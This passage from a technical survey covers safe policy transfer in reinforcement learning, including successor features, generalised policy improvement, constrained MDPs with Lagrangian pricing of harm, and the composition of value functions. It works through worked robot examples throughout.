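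Like any lower bound on total reward, the GPI theorem limits harm once the maximum task reward is known. If the library contains a harmless policy that earns $V_{\text{safe}}$ on the user's task, and no policy can earn more than $V_{\text{top}}$ on it, the expected harm under GPI with exact values is at most

$$\frac{V_{\text{top}} - V_{\text{safe}}}{\lambda}$$

where −λ is the harm weight. For goal B, $V_{\text{top}}$ is 71 and $V_{\text{safe}}$ is 40. A λ of 100 limits the expected harm to 0.31, which is no help. A λ of 1,000 limits it to 0.031 and so rules out always taking the short route. Designers can calculate the λ for any limit they choose, provided that they can bound what the user's task is worth. They can get a crude bound from the highest reward per step and the maximum length of a run.

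If the hazard entry of ψ is off by $e$, the limit on harm includes an extra $2e/(1-\gamma)$, however large λ is, because the error changes the value by λ$e$ and dividing by λ leaves $e$. With $e$ = 0.001, the extra term is 0.2 for γ = 0.99 and 0.012 for six-step runs without discounting. Such small errors are hard to guarantee when neural networks learn ψ or the features.

Changing λ takes little computation if the agent has learned ψ separately from the weights. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026) use one network for ψ and separate weights for reward and cost. The agent uses λ only when choosing an action. In their comparison method, λ is part of the reward during training, so after a large change in λ the agent must relearn its whole value function. In a simulated maze, their agent adapted to relocated danger areas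 within a few interactions. This is evidence of quick adaptation, but it comes with no theorem about the harm done on a new goal.

Another experiment suggests that successor features may need a separate safety mechanism to keep an agent safe. *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines them with a run-time assurance controller, which monitors the agent's actions and overrides dangerous ones. The method improved meaningfully on its baselines only when this controller was used.

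### Making the agent averse to risk

Gimelfarb and colleagues keep GPI but replace the expected total reward with a measure that penalises bad luck. For a random total reward $R$, their agent maximises

$$U_\beta[R] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right]$$

A negative β gives extra weight to low totals, and as β approaches 0, $U_\beta$ becomes the ordinary average. In a grid with two kinds of trap, the agent stored two policies, each optimal for a risk-averse agent on its own task. Even with these policies, ordinary GPI, which compares averages, did not produce the best risk-averse policy. When the agent compared the stored policies by $U_\beta$ instead, GPI found the best risk-averse route by joining parts of both. The theorem for this version has the same form as the original, with $U_\beta$ in place of the average.

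On goal B with a hazard weight of −100, the short route returns 80 with probability 0.9 and −110 otherwise. For β = −0.01, its $U_\beta$ is about 35, so a risk-averse robot prefers the long route, which always returns 40. The exact measure is hard to compute for new goals, so Gimelfarb and colleagues approximate it by the average return plus β/2 times the variance. This approximation gives the short route about 45, so the robot chooses it over the long route.

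Even the exact measure covers the spread of the total reward, not harm. If a task gives a reward of 200 for a shortcut that is certain to break a vase, and the penalty for breaking the vase is 100, the total is the same every time. The agent therefore has no risk to avoid and takes the shortcut, breaking the vase.

### Libraries that cover every weighting

The second GPI theorem gives a poor bound when no earlier task resembles the new one. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) remove this weakness in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* by building a *convex coverage set*, a library that contains an optimal policy for every weighting of the features. They prove that GPI over this library is optimal, without further training, for any goal that is a weighted sum of the features.

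Their algorithm finds the set by checking corners, the weightings at which the best stored policy changes, because the library's shortfall is always greatest at one of them. In the two-route example, if only the penalty varies, the corner is at a penalty of 31, where the two routes are worth the same. The algorithm learns the best policy for a corner, adds it to the library if it is new and recalculates the corners. It stops when the library cannot be improved at any corner. In a test where a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, GPI recovered every policy in the coverage set from three stored ones.

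Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* that the number of policies in a coverage set often grows exponentially with the number of features. They use a smaller library and train an additional policy that chooses which weights to give GPI in each state. These weights can differ from the user's and vary from state to state. The library and this policy together are provably optimal for every weighted sum of the features, and for some goals that are not weighted sums.

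This optimality has both a drawback and a benefit for safety. The optimal policy for goal B with a hazard weight of −100 is the short route, so an agent with a complete library is certain to take it, while an agent with a poorer library might not. But a complete library also always contains a policy with the least possible expected harm, because one of the weightings it covers puts all the weight on harm. The difficulty is getting the agent to select that policy. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) do this in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* by adapting GPI to a separate limit on harm.

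### When the world changes as well

Successor features are totals of what happens in a particular world, so when its transition probabilities change, they become out of date and even GPI's guarantee about reward can fail. Suppose that ice raises the probability of the hazard on the short route from 0.1 to 0.4. For goal B with a hazard weight of −100, the stored ψ still gives this route a value of 61, but its true value is now −10 + 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 100 = 4. GPI chooses this route and gets 4, while the stored policy for the long route would have got 40.

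GPI can also fail when several agents use it at once. Zhao and Li consider teams in which each member applies GPI to its own library. Each member's successor features assume that its teammates still follow their old policies, but the teammates are switching policies too. For any team of two or more, there are tasks on which the team does worse than every joint policy in the library. This can happen even when each agent's reward depends only on its own actions.

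*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) extends the second GPI theorem to worlds that change. It assumes that the transition probabilities, like the rewards, are weighted sums of known features. An agent that knows the new weights can then adjust its stored predictions, but the adjustment is exact only for the next step. Predictions for later steps still use the old transition probabilities. In the icy example, the hazard comes on the first step, so the robot would correctly value the short route at 4. If the hazard came one step later, the robot at the start would still assume the old risk.

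For each stored task $j$, let $\kappa_j$ be a bound on how far its transition probabilities differ from the new ones, added up over all possible next states. It is 0 if nothing has changed and never more than 2. With ρ as the largest error in the learned successor features, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\phi_{\max}\min_j\left(\lVert w-w_j\rVert + \frac{\kappa_j}{1-\gamma}\lVert w_j\rVert\right) + \frac{\gamma\,\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert}{(1-\gamma)^2}\max_j \kappa_j + \lVert w\rVert\,\rho\right]$$

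compared with the best policy for the new goal in the new world. The distance between goals and the learning error are familiar from the older theorem, and the two terms with κ are new. The one under the minimum is small if a single stored task resembles the new one in both its goal and its world. The one with the maximum is small only if every stored task comes from a similar world, because an overestimate from any of them can decide the action. An old policy learned on dry ground can therefore spoil the guarantee for a whole library learned on ice.

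The bound is also very sensitive to κ. Total reward is at most $\phi_{\max}\lVert w\rVert/(1-\gamma)$ in magnitude, so no policy can lose more than twice that. With γ = 0.99, the term with the maximum exceeds this trivial limit as soon as some κ passes about 0.0001, which corresponds to a change of one in twenty thousand in the risk of a single step. With γ = 0.9, the threshold for κ is about 0.011.

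The experimental results are much more favourable than the bound. Nikulski and colleagues used a three-by-four grid with one exit worth 1 and another worth −1, where the agent sometimes slipped sideways when it moved. They trained the agent on four combinations of slip probability and step penalty, then tested it on hundreds of new ones, each time telling it the true rewards and probabilities. It chose the optimal action in 93.6% of states on average, compared with 86.7% for a method that adapts only to new rewards. An average over states doesn't show how many of the mistakes were next to the bad exit. The optimal action can also be unsafe. When the penalty per step is more than about 0.2, the best policy is to head for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one.

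## Transferring policies under a separate safety limit

Designers who use a fixed penalty or harm weight decide how heavily harm counts against reward before they know what the user's goal is worth. They can instead fix a limit on expected harm and let the agent compute the weight for each goal. An MDP with such a limit, $V_c^\pi \le \xi$, is a *constrained MDP*.

### Turning a limit into a price

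The usual method charges a price λ for each unit of expected harm above the limit:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V_r^\pi - \lambda\,(V_c^\pi - \xi)$$

This expression is the *Lagrangian*, and λ is its *multiplier*. For any fixed λ, the policy that maximises $L$ is the best policy when the penalty is λ.

Let $d(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $L$ over all policies. If a policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so $L$ is at least the policy's task reward. Therefore $d(\lambda)$ is at least the best reward available within the limit. The lowest value of $d$ equals that best reward, by a theorem called *strong duality*. The λ that gives this lowest value is the optimal multiplier, $\lambda^*$.

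For goal B, the short route earns 71 with an expected harm of 0.1, and the long route earns 40 with none. A robot that takes the short route with probability $p$ earns $40 + 31p$ and has an expected harm of $0.1p$. With a limit of 0.05, it can take the short route half the time and earn 55.5. The Lagrangian is

$$L = 40 + 0.05\lambda + p\,(31 - 0.1\lambda)$$

If λ is below 310, $L$ is highest at $p = 1$, which gives $d(\lambda) = 71 - 0.05\lambda$. If λ is above 310, $L$ is highest at $p = 0$, which gives $d(\lambda) = 40 + 0.05\lambda$. The minimum of $d$ is 55.5, at λ = 310, which matches the theorem. The multiplier is also the rate at which the achievable reward rises with the limit, so raising the limit by 0.01 would allow 3.1 more reward. For the first goal, $\lambda^*$ is 31.

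### Pricing harm with stored policies

Feng and colleagues apply this idea to a library of policies. They assume that reward and cost are both weighted sums of the same features, with weights $w$ for reward and $v$ for cost. The successor features of a stored policy then give two separate values on a new task, $Q_r = \psi \cdot w$ and $Q_c = \psi \cdot v$. (The paper uses a safety signal that must stay above a threshold τ. Using costs instead only changes the signs.) With an estimate $\hat\lambda$ of the new task's multiplier, the agent follows

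$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \left\{ Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \hat\lambda\, Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a) \right\}$$

This is GPI with a harm weight of $-\hat\lambda$, which the agent can now estimate without training on the new task.

To do so, it treats the stored policies as the only ones available. Starting from λ = 0, it finds the stored policy with the highest Lagrangian at the current λ and then updates the price:

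$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(V_c - \xi)\}$$

where η is a step size. The price rises if the selected policy does more harm than the limit allows, and falls if it does less. If some random mixture of the stored policies meets the limit and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, λ converges to the optimal multiplier for such mixtures.

The paper's main text, algorithm and proof all give a different update, which is wrong. It subtracts $\eta(V_r - \tau)$, where $V_r$ is the task reward. The correct term is $\eta(V_c - \tau)$, where $V_c$ is the safety value, because λ multiplies only the safety value in the Lagrangian. For goal B, the printed rule would subtract about 71η at every step, so λ would stay at 0 and harm would not be penalized. With the correct term, the proof works. Feng and colleagues' code probably uses the correct term, since their estimated multipliers led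 to fewer failures than λ = 0 did.

Even a correct update can give a bad value of $\hat\lambda$, because GPI can choose actions that no stored policy would take. If the library contains only the long route, the limit doesn't bind and $\hat\lambda$ is 0. With that value, GPI takes the short route, as in the previous section, and causes twice the permitted harm.

Feng and colleagues also recalculate $\hat\lambda$ during a run, each time from the agent's current state. Each recalculation applies the full limit to future harm and ignores risks the agent has already taken. On the bridge from the previous section, where each crossing carries a risk of 0.05, every stored policy meets a limit of 0.06 from either platform, so $\hat\lambda$ is always 0. If a user rewards each crossing, the robot therefore keeps going back and forth, just as it did without a limit.

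### What the transfer theorem bounds

Feng and colleagues' Proposition 1 compares the Lagrangian value of the best policy within the limit, calculated at $\lambda^*$, with that of the transferred policy, calculated at $\hat\lambda$. For every stored task $i$, the difference is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\lVert w-w_i\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda^* v-\lambda_i^* v_i\rVert + |\lambda^*-\hat\lambda| + \varepsilon(1+\hat\lambda)\Big) + 2\xi\,|\lambda^*-\lambda_i^*|$$

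The term with $w$ measures how far the new goal is from the stored one, as in the ordinary GPI theorem. The next term compares the two tasks' harm weights, each scaled by its optimal multiplier. The bound then adds the error in the estimated multiplier and the error in the learned values, which grows with $\hat\lambda$ because the agent multiplies its harm estimates by $\hat\lambda$. The last term is also large if the two tasks have very different optimal multipliers. Goal B has the same hazard as the first goal, but its multiplier is 310 instead of 31, so the bound is weak even though the safety objective is unchanged.

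A small bound doesn't keep harm under the limit either. Suppose that goal B is itself a stored task, all values are exact and $\hat\lambda$ is 310. Every term in the bound is then zero, and the proposition guarantees a Lagrangian value of at least 55.5. The long route has a value of 40 + 310 × 0.05 = 55.5, and the short route has a value of 71 − 310 × 0.05 = 55.5. The robot can therefore satisfy the guarantee by taking the short route every time, which causes twice the permitted harm.

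As with the earlier reward bounds, we can use the guarantee to derive a limit on harm if we know the highest possible task reward. For goal B, that limit is 0.1, which equals the risk of the short route, so it rules out nothing.

The same library could support a stronger guarantee. Feng and colleagues use mixtures of stored policies only to calculate $\hat\lambda$, but an agent could also act on a mixture by picking a stored policy at random at the start of each run and following it to the end. Its expected harm would be the average of the policies' harms, weighted by the probabilities of picking them. A small linear programme can find the probabilities that give the most reward while keeping this average within ξ. If some mixture meets the limit and the transition probabilities stay the same, the limit would hold for every later goal, up to the error in the learned harm values. For goal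 B, the agent would choose between the two routes with equal probability, which is the best policy within the limit. However, the agent could no longer improve on its stored policies by switching between them during a run.

### How the method performed

Feng and colleagues tested their method in three simulations. In the first, a 13-by-13 grid of four rooms with traps, the agent trained on 128 tasks for 20,000 steps each. Each task had newly drawn rewards between −1 and 1 for three kinds of object. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2, and entering a trap carried a penalty of 0.1. In the second, a two-jointed arm trained on four target positions and then faced eight others. Half of the targets lay at the centre of an unsafe region, so the task reward encouraged the arm to enter it. The third was a Safety Gym environment where a button inside a trap gave a reward.

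The method generally had the fewest failures, and its rewards rose as the number of tasks grew. The comparison included ordinary GPI with the cost added to the reward, Gimelfarb and colleagues' risk-averse version, and two methods that learn each task under a limit without reusing policies. Those two did not converge in the time allowed. In the four-room grid, estimating λ led to fewer failures than fixing it at 0 or 1. Some failures occurred because the agent explored by taking random actions 12% of the time. When the researchers turned exploration off after task 64, failures almost stopped.

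These results support adjusting the penalty weight λ, but the fixed weights were weak baselines. With λ = 1, the penalty for a trap is only 0.1 when the reward for the goal is 2, and Feng and colleagues did not test a larger fixed weight. The discounted limits are also hard to interpret. In the grid, the limit was 0.000005 with γ = 0.95, which practically bans traps, because a policy that is certain to visit a trap even once exceeds it unless the visit comes in the last few of 200 steps. For the arm, the limit was 0.1 with γ = 0.9. If each step in an unsafe region adds a penalty of 0.1 before discounting, an arm that enters one after 22 steps and stays there for the remaining 478 is within the limit, as measured from the start.

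### When no price picks out the best policy

Even with a perfect estimate of λ, maximising the penalised reward won't necessarily lead the robot to toss a coin. For goal B, every mixture has the same Lagrangian value at λ = 310, so the half-and-half mixture scores no better than any other.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem also arises in simple, practical tasks. In its example, a robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. The best policy picks between the two available moves at random, which gives each place a third of the time.

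Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for each step in one region and $\lambda_2$ for each step in the other. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are 1, all policies earn the same. No fixed weights therefore make the right policy earn more than every other policy, which is evidence that a well-chosen reward cannot always replace a constraint.

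The remedy is to keep changing the multipliers while the robot is in use. They are added to the state, so that during training the agent learns what to do at every combination of multiplier values. In use, the agent raises a requirement's multiplier when it has fallen behind on that requirement and lowers it when it is ahead, so the multiplier records past shortfalls. The policy the agent follows at any moment does not solve the constrained problem on its own, but the agent switches between such policies often enough to meet the requirements on average.

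The theorem assumes that some policy exceeds every requirement by a positive margin, that rewards are bounded and that each measurement of the recent past is unbiased. Under these assumptions, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1. The average task reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ bounds how far one step's reward can be from its requirement. In a larger test, an agent had to monitor four regions for at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

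To see what this guarantee means for harm in the two-route example, suppose the robot pursues goal B repeatedly and updates λ after each run, with η = 10. A run that ends in the hazard raises λ by 9.5, and any other run lowers it by 0.5, to a minimum of zero. Starting from λ = 0, the robot takes the short route for roughly its first 600 runs, which causes twice the permitted harm on average. After that, λ stays around 310 and the average harm over all runs approaches 0.05. The number of harmful runs is always at most 5% of all runs plus 32. With η = 1, the excess over 5% could reach 311 runs, but the guaranteed upper bound on lost reward would fall from 4.5 to about 0.5.

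Switching to a new goal can cause another period of harm above the limit. If λ has settled near 31 for the first goal and the user then switches to goal B, the robot takes the short route until λ has climbed to 310. Feng and colleagues' estimate could supply a better starting value. If λ started at 310, the excess would be less than one harmful run. The robot would also need the best policy for the new goal at every value of λ, and Alegre and colleagues' coverage sets provide this without further training for any weighted sum of the features. Together these methods could give a zero-shot guarantee on average harm, but none of these papers proves one for the combination.

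Designers who would accept less reward can use a penalty large enough to keep harm within the limit, even if it doesn't yield the best policy. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023) derive such a penalty in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*. Their agent keeps the cost of the current run in its state and pays a penalty in proportion to that cost if the total exceeds the limit. The expected cost is certain to stay within the limit if the penalty rate is at least

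$$\frac{V_{\text{top}} - V_{\text{strict}}}{\xi - m}$$

where $V_{\text{top}}$ is the highest possible task reward, $V_{\text{strict}}$ is the highest for a policy that never exceeds the limit in any run, and $m$ is the largest expected cost that any policy can incur from runs within the limit. For goal B, $V_{\text{strict}}$ is 40 and $m$ is 0, so the formula gives 31/0.05 = 620. The robot then takes the long route and earns 40 instead of 55.5. The formula fails if $m$ equals ξ, and the numerator depends on the user's goal. Jiang and colleagues also give a threshold that limits the probability of exceeding the cost limit in a run.

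### Methods with similar aims or names

The risk-averse version of GPI by Gimelfarb and colleagues sets no safety limit. Instead, it lowers the value of any action whose total reward varies, whether the variation comes from harm or from good luck. For example, an object that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing has an average reward of 0.1 and a variance of 0.19. With β = −2, its approximate risk-averse value is 0.1 − 0.19 = −0.09, so the agent avoids it even though it can't do any harm. When Feng and colleagues added objects with a 5% chance of a reward, the risk-averse agent avoided them, while their own agent collected them. When traps did harm only 5% of the time, the two methods were about equally safe.

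The constraints in "constrained GPI" apply to value estimates and not to harm, although the name suggests a safety method. *Constrained GPI for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) addresses the errors that neural networks make on unfamiliar goals. Kim, Park and Kim prove that if a new goal's weights are a weighted sum of known tasks' weights, the best possible value on the new goal lies between two bounds that the agent can calculate from those tasks. The lower bound is the highest value that any stored policy has on the new goal. The upper bound is the sum of the known tasks' best values, each multiplied by the task's weight in that weighted sum, with the lowest possible value replacing the best value where the weight is negative. If the network's estimate falls outside this range, the agent replaces it with the nearer bound.

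In a grid world, agents trained to collect one kind of object at a time were then given goals with some objects to avoid. This correction changed about a fifth of the agent's actions and raised its score. It would not help with goal B at a hazard weight of −100. If the known tasks are goal B without the hazard and the hazard alone, the bounds give exactly 61 for the short route and 40 for the long one. These estimates are perfect, but the short route still scores higher, so the robot goes past the hazard.

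*Forward-backward* methods learn, before any reward is specified, a family of policies that should include the best one for every reward function. In practice these policies are nearly deterministic, because an ordinary reward never requires randomness. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) adds entropy regularisation so that the family also includes random policies and can represent the coin toss directly. The objective can then be any differentiable function of how often the agent takes each action in each state.

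A strict limit isn't differentiable, but a designer can approximate it by penalising the square of the amount by which expected harm exceeds the limit. For goal B, if the designer subtracts 155,000 times this square from the objective, the optimal policy takes the short route 51% of the time and has an expected harm of 0.051. An ordinary penalty can't make this mix of routes the only optimum, because it subtracts the same amount for each unit of harm.

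Bagatella and colleagues prove that, for any such objective, their family contains a policy whose score is as close to the best as desired. They assume exact training and representations of unlimited size. The proof shows only that the policy exists, so the agent has to search for it. In the experiments, the agent drew 1,024 candidates and used a learned model to predict how each would behave.

In one small test, the agent had to spend as much time as possible in a target area, but less than 90% of its total time. It moved once and then stayed where it landed, so a policy with a fixed first move spent either all of its time in the area or none. Ordinary forward-backward policies scored 0, as did the new method without a separate generative model to predict behaviour. With that model, the new method averaged 0.65 over three training runs, with a confidence interval of ±0.52. On constrained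 tasks with simulated robots, it showed no clear advantage over the ordinary method.

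## Adding and averaging value functions in entropy-regularised learning

GPI and its constrained version calculate the reward each stored policy would earn on a new goal. A simpler method stores one optimal value function for safety and another for the user's goal, then adds or averages them. In ordinary reinforcement learning this method has no guarantee, and in the two-route example it overestimated the reward the robot could earn. Entropy regularisation makes some combinations exact and gives others an error bound.

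### Soft values

A more general form of the entropy bonus compares the agent's policy π with a default policy $\pi_0$. In each state the agent pays α times the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

which is zero if the two policies agree and grows as they move apart. If the default is to pick every action with equal probability, this price equals the entropy bonus up to a constant per step. The default can also be something more useful, such as a policy copied from human demonstrations. The best policy and its value are

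$$\pi(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha}, \qquad V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$$

The value $V$ is a *soft maximum* of the action values. For two actions worth 10 and 0, and a default policy that chooses each with equal probability, $V$ is 9.9 at a temperature of 0.1, 9.3 at a temperature of 1 and 5.6 at a temperature of 20. As the temperature rises, $V$ falls from near the maximum of 10 towards the average of 5.

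Suppose that each action has one certain outcome and that there is no discounting. Then $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, and for $z = e^{V/\alpha}$ the formula for $V$ becomes

$$z(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\alpha}\,z(s')$$

The rewards and the default policy are known, so this equation is linear in $z$. The ordinary Bellman equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum.

Random outcomes normally destroy the linearity, because the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, preserves it by letting the agent set the probabilities of the next state directly. The agent is penalised by the KL divergence between these probabilities and the passive dynamics, which are the probabilities of the next state if the agent does nothing. An MDP of this kind is called *linearly solvable*.

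This is a strong assumption for safety. If the passive dynamics carry a robot into a hazard with probability 0.1, the robot can reduce that probability to zero for a penalty of α log(1/0.9), or about 0.1α. *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control* (Dvijotham and Todorov, 2012) describes the key restriction as a requirement that noise and controls act in the same subspace. The model suits a tremor that the robot can suppress with some effort, but not ice that makes it slip whatever it does.

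### Exact composition for "or"

Suppose an agent has solved several tasks that share their dynamics, their step rewards and their final states, and differ only in the rewards $g_k$ for ending in each final state. A user now wants any one of these goals, with positive weights $w_k$ for their importance. The new final reward is the soft maximum

$$g = \alpha\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{g_k/\alpha}$$

At the final states, the new $z$ is therefore the weighted sum of the old ones, $\sum_k w_k z_k$. Everywhere else, all the $z_k$ satisfy the same linear equation with the same coefficients, and a weighted sum of solutions is again a solution. So in every state

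$$V(s) = \alpha\log\sum_k w_k\,e^{V_k(s)/\alpha}$$

This is the exact optimal value for the new task, and the agent has it without any training. If the step rewards differed, the coefficients would change and the argument would fail.

The new policy is a weighted average of the old ones. Policy $k$ has weight $m_k(s) = w_k z_k(s)/\sum_j w_j z_j(s)$, which is larger in states where its own goal is easy to reach. Todorov mixed the controllers for two targets in a simulated two-joint arm. The hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something pushed it on the way.

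Under these weights, the agent behaves as if it had drawn one stored task at the start, with probabilities $m_k$, and followed that task's policy to the end. Multiplying the probabilities along a whole run shows this. The agent's expected harm is therefore a weighted average of the stored policies' expected harms, so it can't exceed the worst of them. This limit on harm holds for every later goal that is an "or" of goals in the library. It doesn't cover goal B, because goal B changes the step rewards.

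In *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019) prove the same formula for agents that choose ordinary actions, provided that every action has a deterministic outcome. They also let the temperature fall to zero, which turns the soft maximum into a plain one, $Q = \max_k Q_k$. An agent that acts on this maximum always takes an action that one of the stored policies would take, so the safety guarantee for the stricter version of GPI also covers it, under the same condition on the library.

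The paper's counterexample shows why the outcomes must be certain. An agent makes one move, which ends in a red, purple or blue state. Action a leads to purple with probability 0.8 and to red or blue with probability 0.1 each. Action b leads to blue with probability 0.8 and to red or purple with probability 0.1 each. Action c leads to purple or blue with probability 0.5 each.

One stored task gives a reward of 1 for purple and the other gives 1 for blue. For "purple or blue", action c always succeeds. But the composed agent compares actions by the higher of their two stored values, which is 0.5 for c and 0.8 for both a and b, so it chooses a or b and ends in red one time in ten. If red were a hazard, the agent could have avoided it by choosing c, without losing any reward.

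Designers who want to use this theorem for safety have to put the safety penalty into every task in the library, because the penalty almost vanishes when the safety task is combined by "or" with a task that lacks it. Suppose the safety task gives −100 for ending in a hazard and 0 for ending anywhere else, while the user's task gives 0 for the hazard. With equal weights and a temperature of 1, their "or" gives the hazard a final reward of −0.7.

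### Averaging values for "and"

A user who wants a goal reached without harm wants "and". *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an exact "and" for certain tasks that end in a goal state. For rewards of any other kind, Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, offer an approximation. The combined reward is the average of the two rewards, and the agent uses the average of the two best soft value functions, $Q_\Sigma = \frac12(Q_1^* + Q_2^*)$, as if it were the best value function $Q_C^*$ for the combined reward. They prove that

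$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_C^*(s,a) \;\ge\; Q_\Sigma(s,a) - C(s,a)$$

The first inequality means that the average of the two optimal values never underestimates the optimal value for the average reward. This is because any policy's value on the average reward is the average of its values on the two rewards, and each of those is at most the optimal value for that reward.

The possible overestimate $C$ depends on how much the two best policies disagree. For a temperature of 1 it satisfies

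$$C(s,a) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\tfrac12 D(\pi_1,\pi_2\,|\,s') + \max_{a'} C(s',a')\right], \qquad D = -2\log\sum_{a}\sqrt{\pi_1(a|s')\,\pi_2(a|s')}$$

$D$ is the *Rényi divergence* of order ½. It is zero if the policies agree and infinite if they have no action in common. The equation has the form of a Bellman equation with disagreement in place of reward, so $C$ is what an adversary could collect by steering the agent to the states where its two policies disagree most. (The published lemma leaves out the factor ½, although its proof includes it. The bound is true either way but looser without it.)

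A second theorem bounds how much worse the agent that acts on $Q_\Sigma$ does than the best policy for the combined reward. The loss is at most the discounted sum of $C$ over the states and actions the agent goes on to meet. Haarnoja and colleagues call this bound "likely quite loose".

### Two doors

Suppose an agent with two objectives must choose between two doors. Door one leads to a room with two exits. One exit earns 10 on the first objective and nothing on the second, and the other does the reverse. Door two earns 6 on each objective.

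Without regularisation or discounting, the best value of door one is 10 for each objective. The averaged values are therefore 10 for door one and 6 for door two, so the agent takes door one. It can then use only one exit, and its average reward is 5. Each value function is correct for its own objective, but only for an agent that pursues that objective alone for the rest of the run.

At a temperature of 1, with a default policy that picks doors and exits evenly, the averaged value of door one is 9.3 and the true value is 5. Half the Rényi divergence in the room is 4.3, so here $C$ exactly equals the overestimate. The agent takes door one 96% of the time. The theorem limits the agent's loss to 4.2, and the agent loses 1.1.

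More randomness makes the averaged values more accurate. At a temperature of 20, the averaged value of door one is only 5.6, so the agent prefers door two. But at that temperature it chooses almost at random and takes door two only 50.5% of the time, which makes it poorly suited to work near a hazard.

Averaging worked well on a real robot arm when the objectives were compatible. Haarnoja and colleagues trained one policy to stack Lego blocks and another to avoid a fixed obstacle while moving towards the target block. With the obstacle present, the stacking policy alone hit it in all ten trials but still stacked the blocks in three. The avoidance policy alone never stacked them. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks in all ten trials. This is impressive for such a simple rule, but ten trials without a collision are compatible with a collision rate as high as 26%.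 The two objectives also conflicted little, because the avoidance policy was rewarded for moving towards the block.

*Will it Blend?* (van Niekerk, James and colleagues, 2018) reports a milder failure in the task of collecting objects that are both blue and square. An agent in a video game had learned to collect blue objects and, separately, to collect squares. Averaging the two value functions usually led it to the blue square, but it behaved suboptimally near squares of another colour, where the averaged values had a local peak.

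### Adding a safety value to a task value

An overestimate compromises safety only if it leads to harm, which it need not do in a world without randomness. Suppose the penalty for failure is λ and there is no discounting. The optimal safety value of an action is then 0 if the action keeps the agent in the safe set and −λ if it doesn't. If the agent adds this to the task values and takes the action with the highest sum, it stays in the safe set as long as λ exceeds the largest difference between the task values of two actions in the same state. The agent may still miss out on reward. If door one leads to a prize that the agent can get only by causing harm, the agent may go in, find that the penalty outweighs the prize, and leave with nothing.

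The same error can be serious when outcomes are partly random. In the bridge example, each crossing has a 0.05 probability of a fall that ends the run. Suppose a fall gives a reward of −100, the user's goal gives a reward of 4 for each attempt, and the robot can make up to twenty attempts or stop at any time. Each attempt has an expected combined reward of 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1, so the best policy for the combined reward never crosses.

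The best task value of the first attempt is 51.3, calculated as if the robot will go on crossing. Its best safety value is −5, calculated as if the robot will stop straight afterwards. The sum is 46.3, against 0 for stopping, so the robot crosses. It repeats the mistake until only one attempt remains, with a 62% chance of falling along the way. A penalty just above 80 would deter an agent that optimised the combined reward, but deterring one that adds the two value functions takes a penalty above 1,026.

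Haarnoja and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this outcome, because it bounds the loss of combined reward, and the bound grows with the disagreement between the policies. A safe policy and a task policy disagree most when the user's goal leads the agent towards danger, so the guarantee is weakest for the goals that matter most to safety. The theorem also assumes that the optimal value function for the user's goal is already available. For a new goal, the agent must first learn that function, presumably somewhere that failures do no damage.

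### Learning the correction

Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, call averaging "compositional optimism" and show how to remove the overestimate. For a reward that gives one task the weight $b$ and the other $1-b$, they prove that the best soft value is exactly

$$Q_b^*(s,a) = b\,Q_1^*(s,a) + (1-b)\,Q_2^*(s,a) - C_b(s,a)$$

where the correction satisfies

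$$C_b(s,a) = -\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\log\sum_{a'}\pi_1(a'|s')^{b}\,\pi_2(a'|s')^{1-b}\,e^{-C_b(s',a')/\alpha}\right]$$

This correction resembles Haarnoja and colleagues' $C$, but it weighs later disagreements by how likely the combined policy is to meet them, instead of assuming the worst. With two doors, no discounting and a temperature of 1, the correction is 4.3 for door one and 0 for door two. The corrected values are 5 and 6, so the agent prefers door two. The result holds for random outcomes and any bounded rewards.

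The formula contains the two policies and the transition probabilities but no rewards. An agent can therefore learn the correction from old experience without knowing both tasks' rewards at each step. By contrast, GPI with successor features requires the agent to observe all the features during training.

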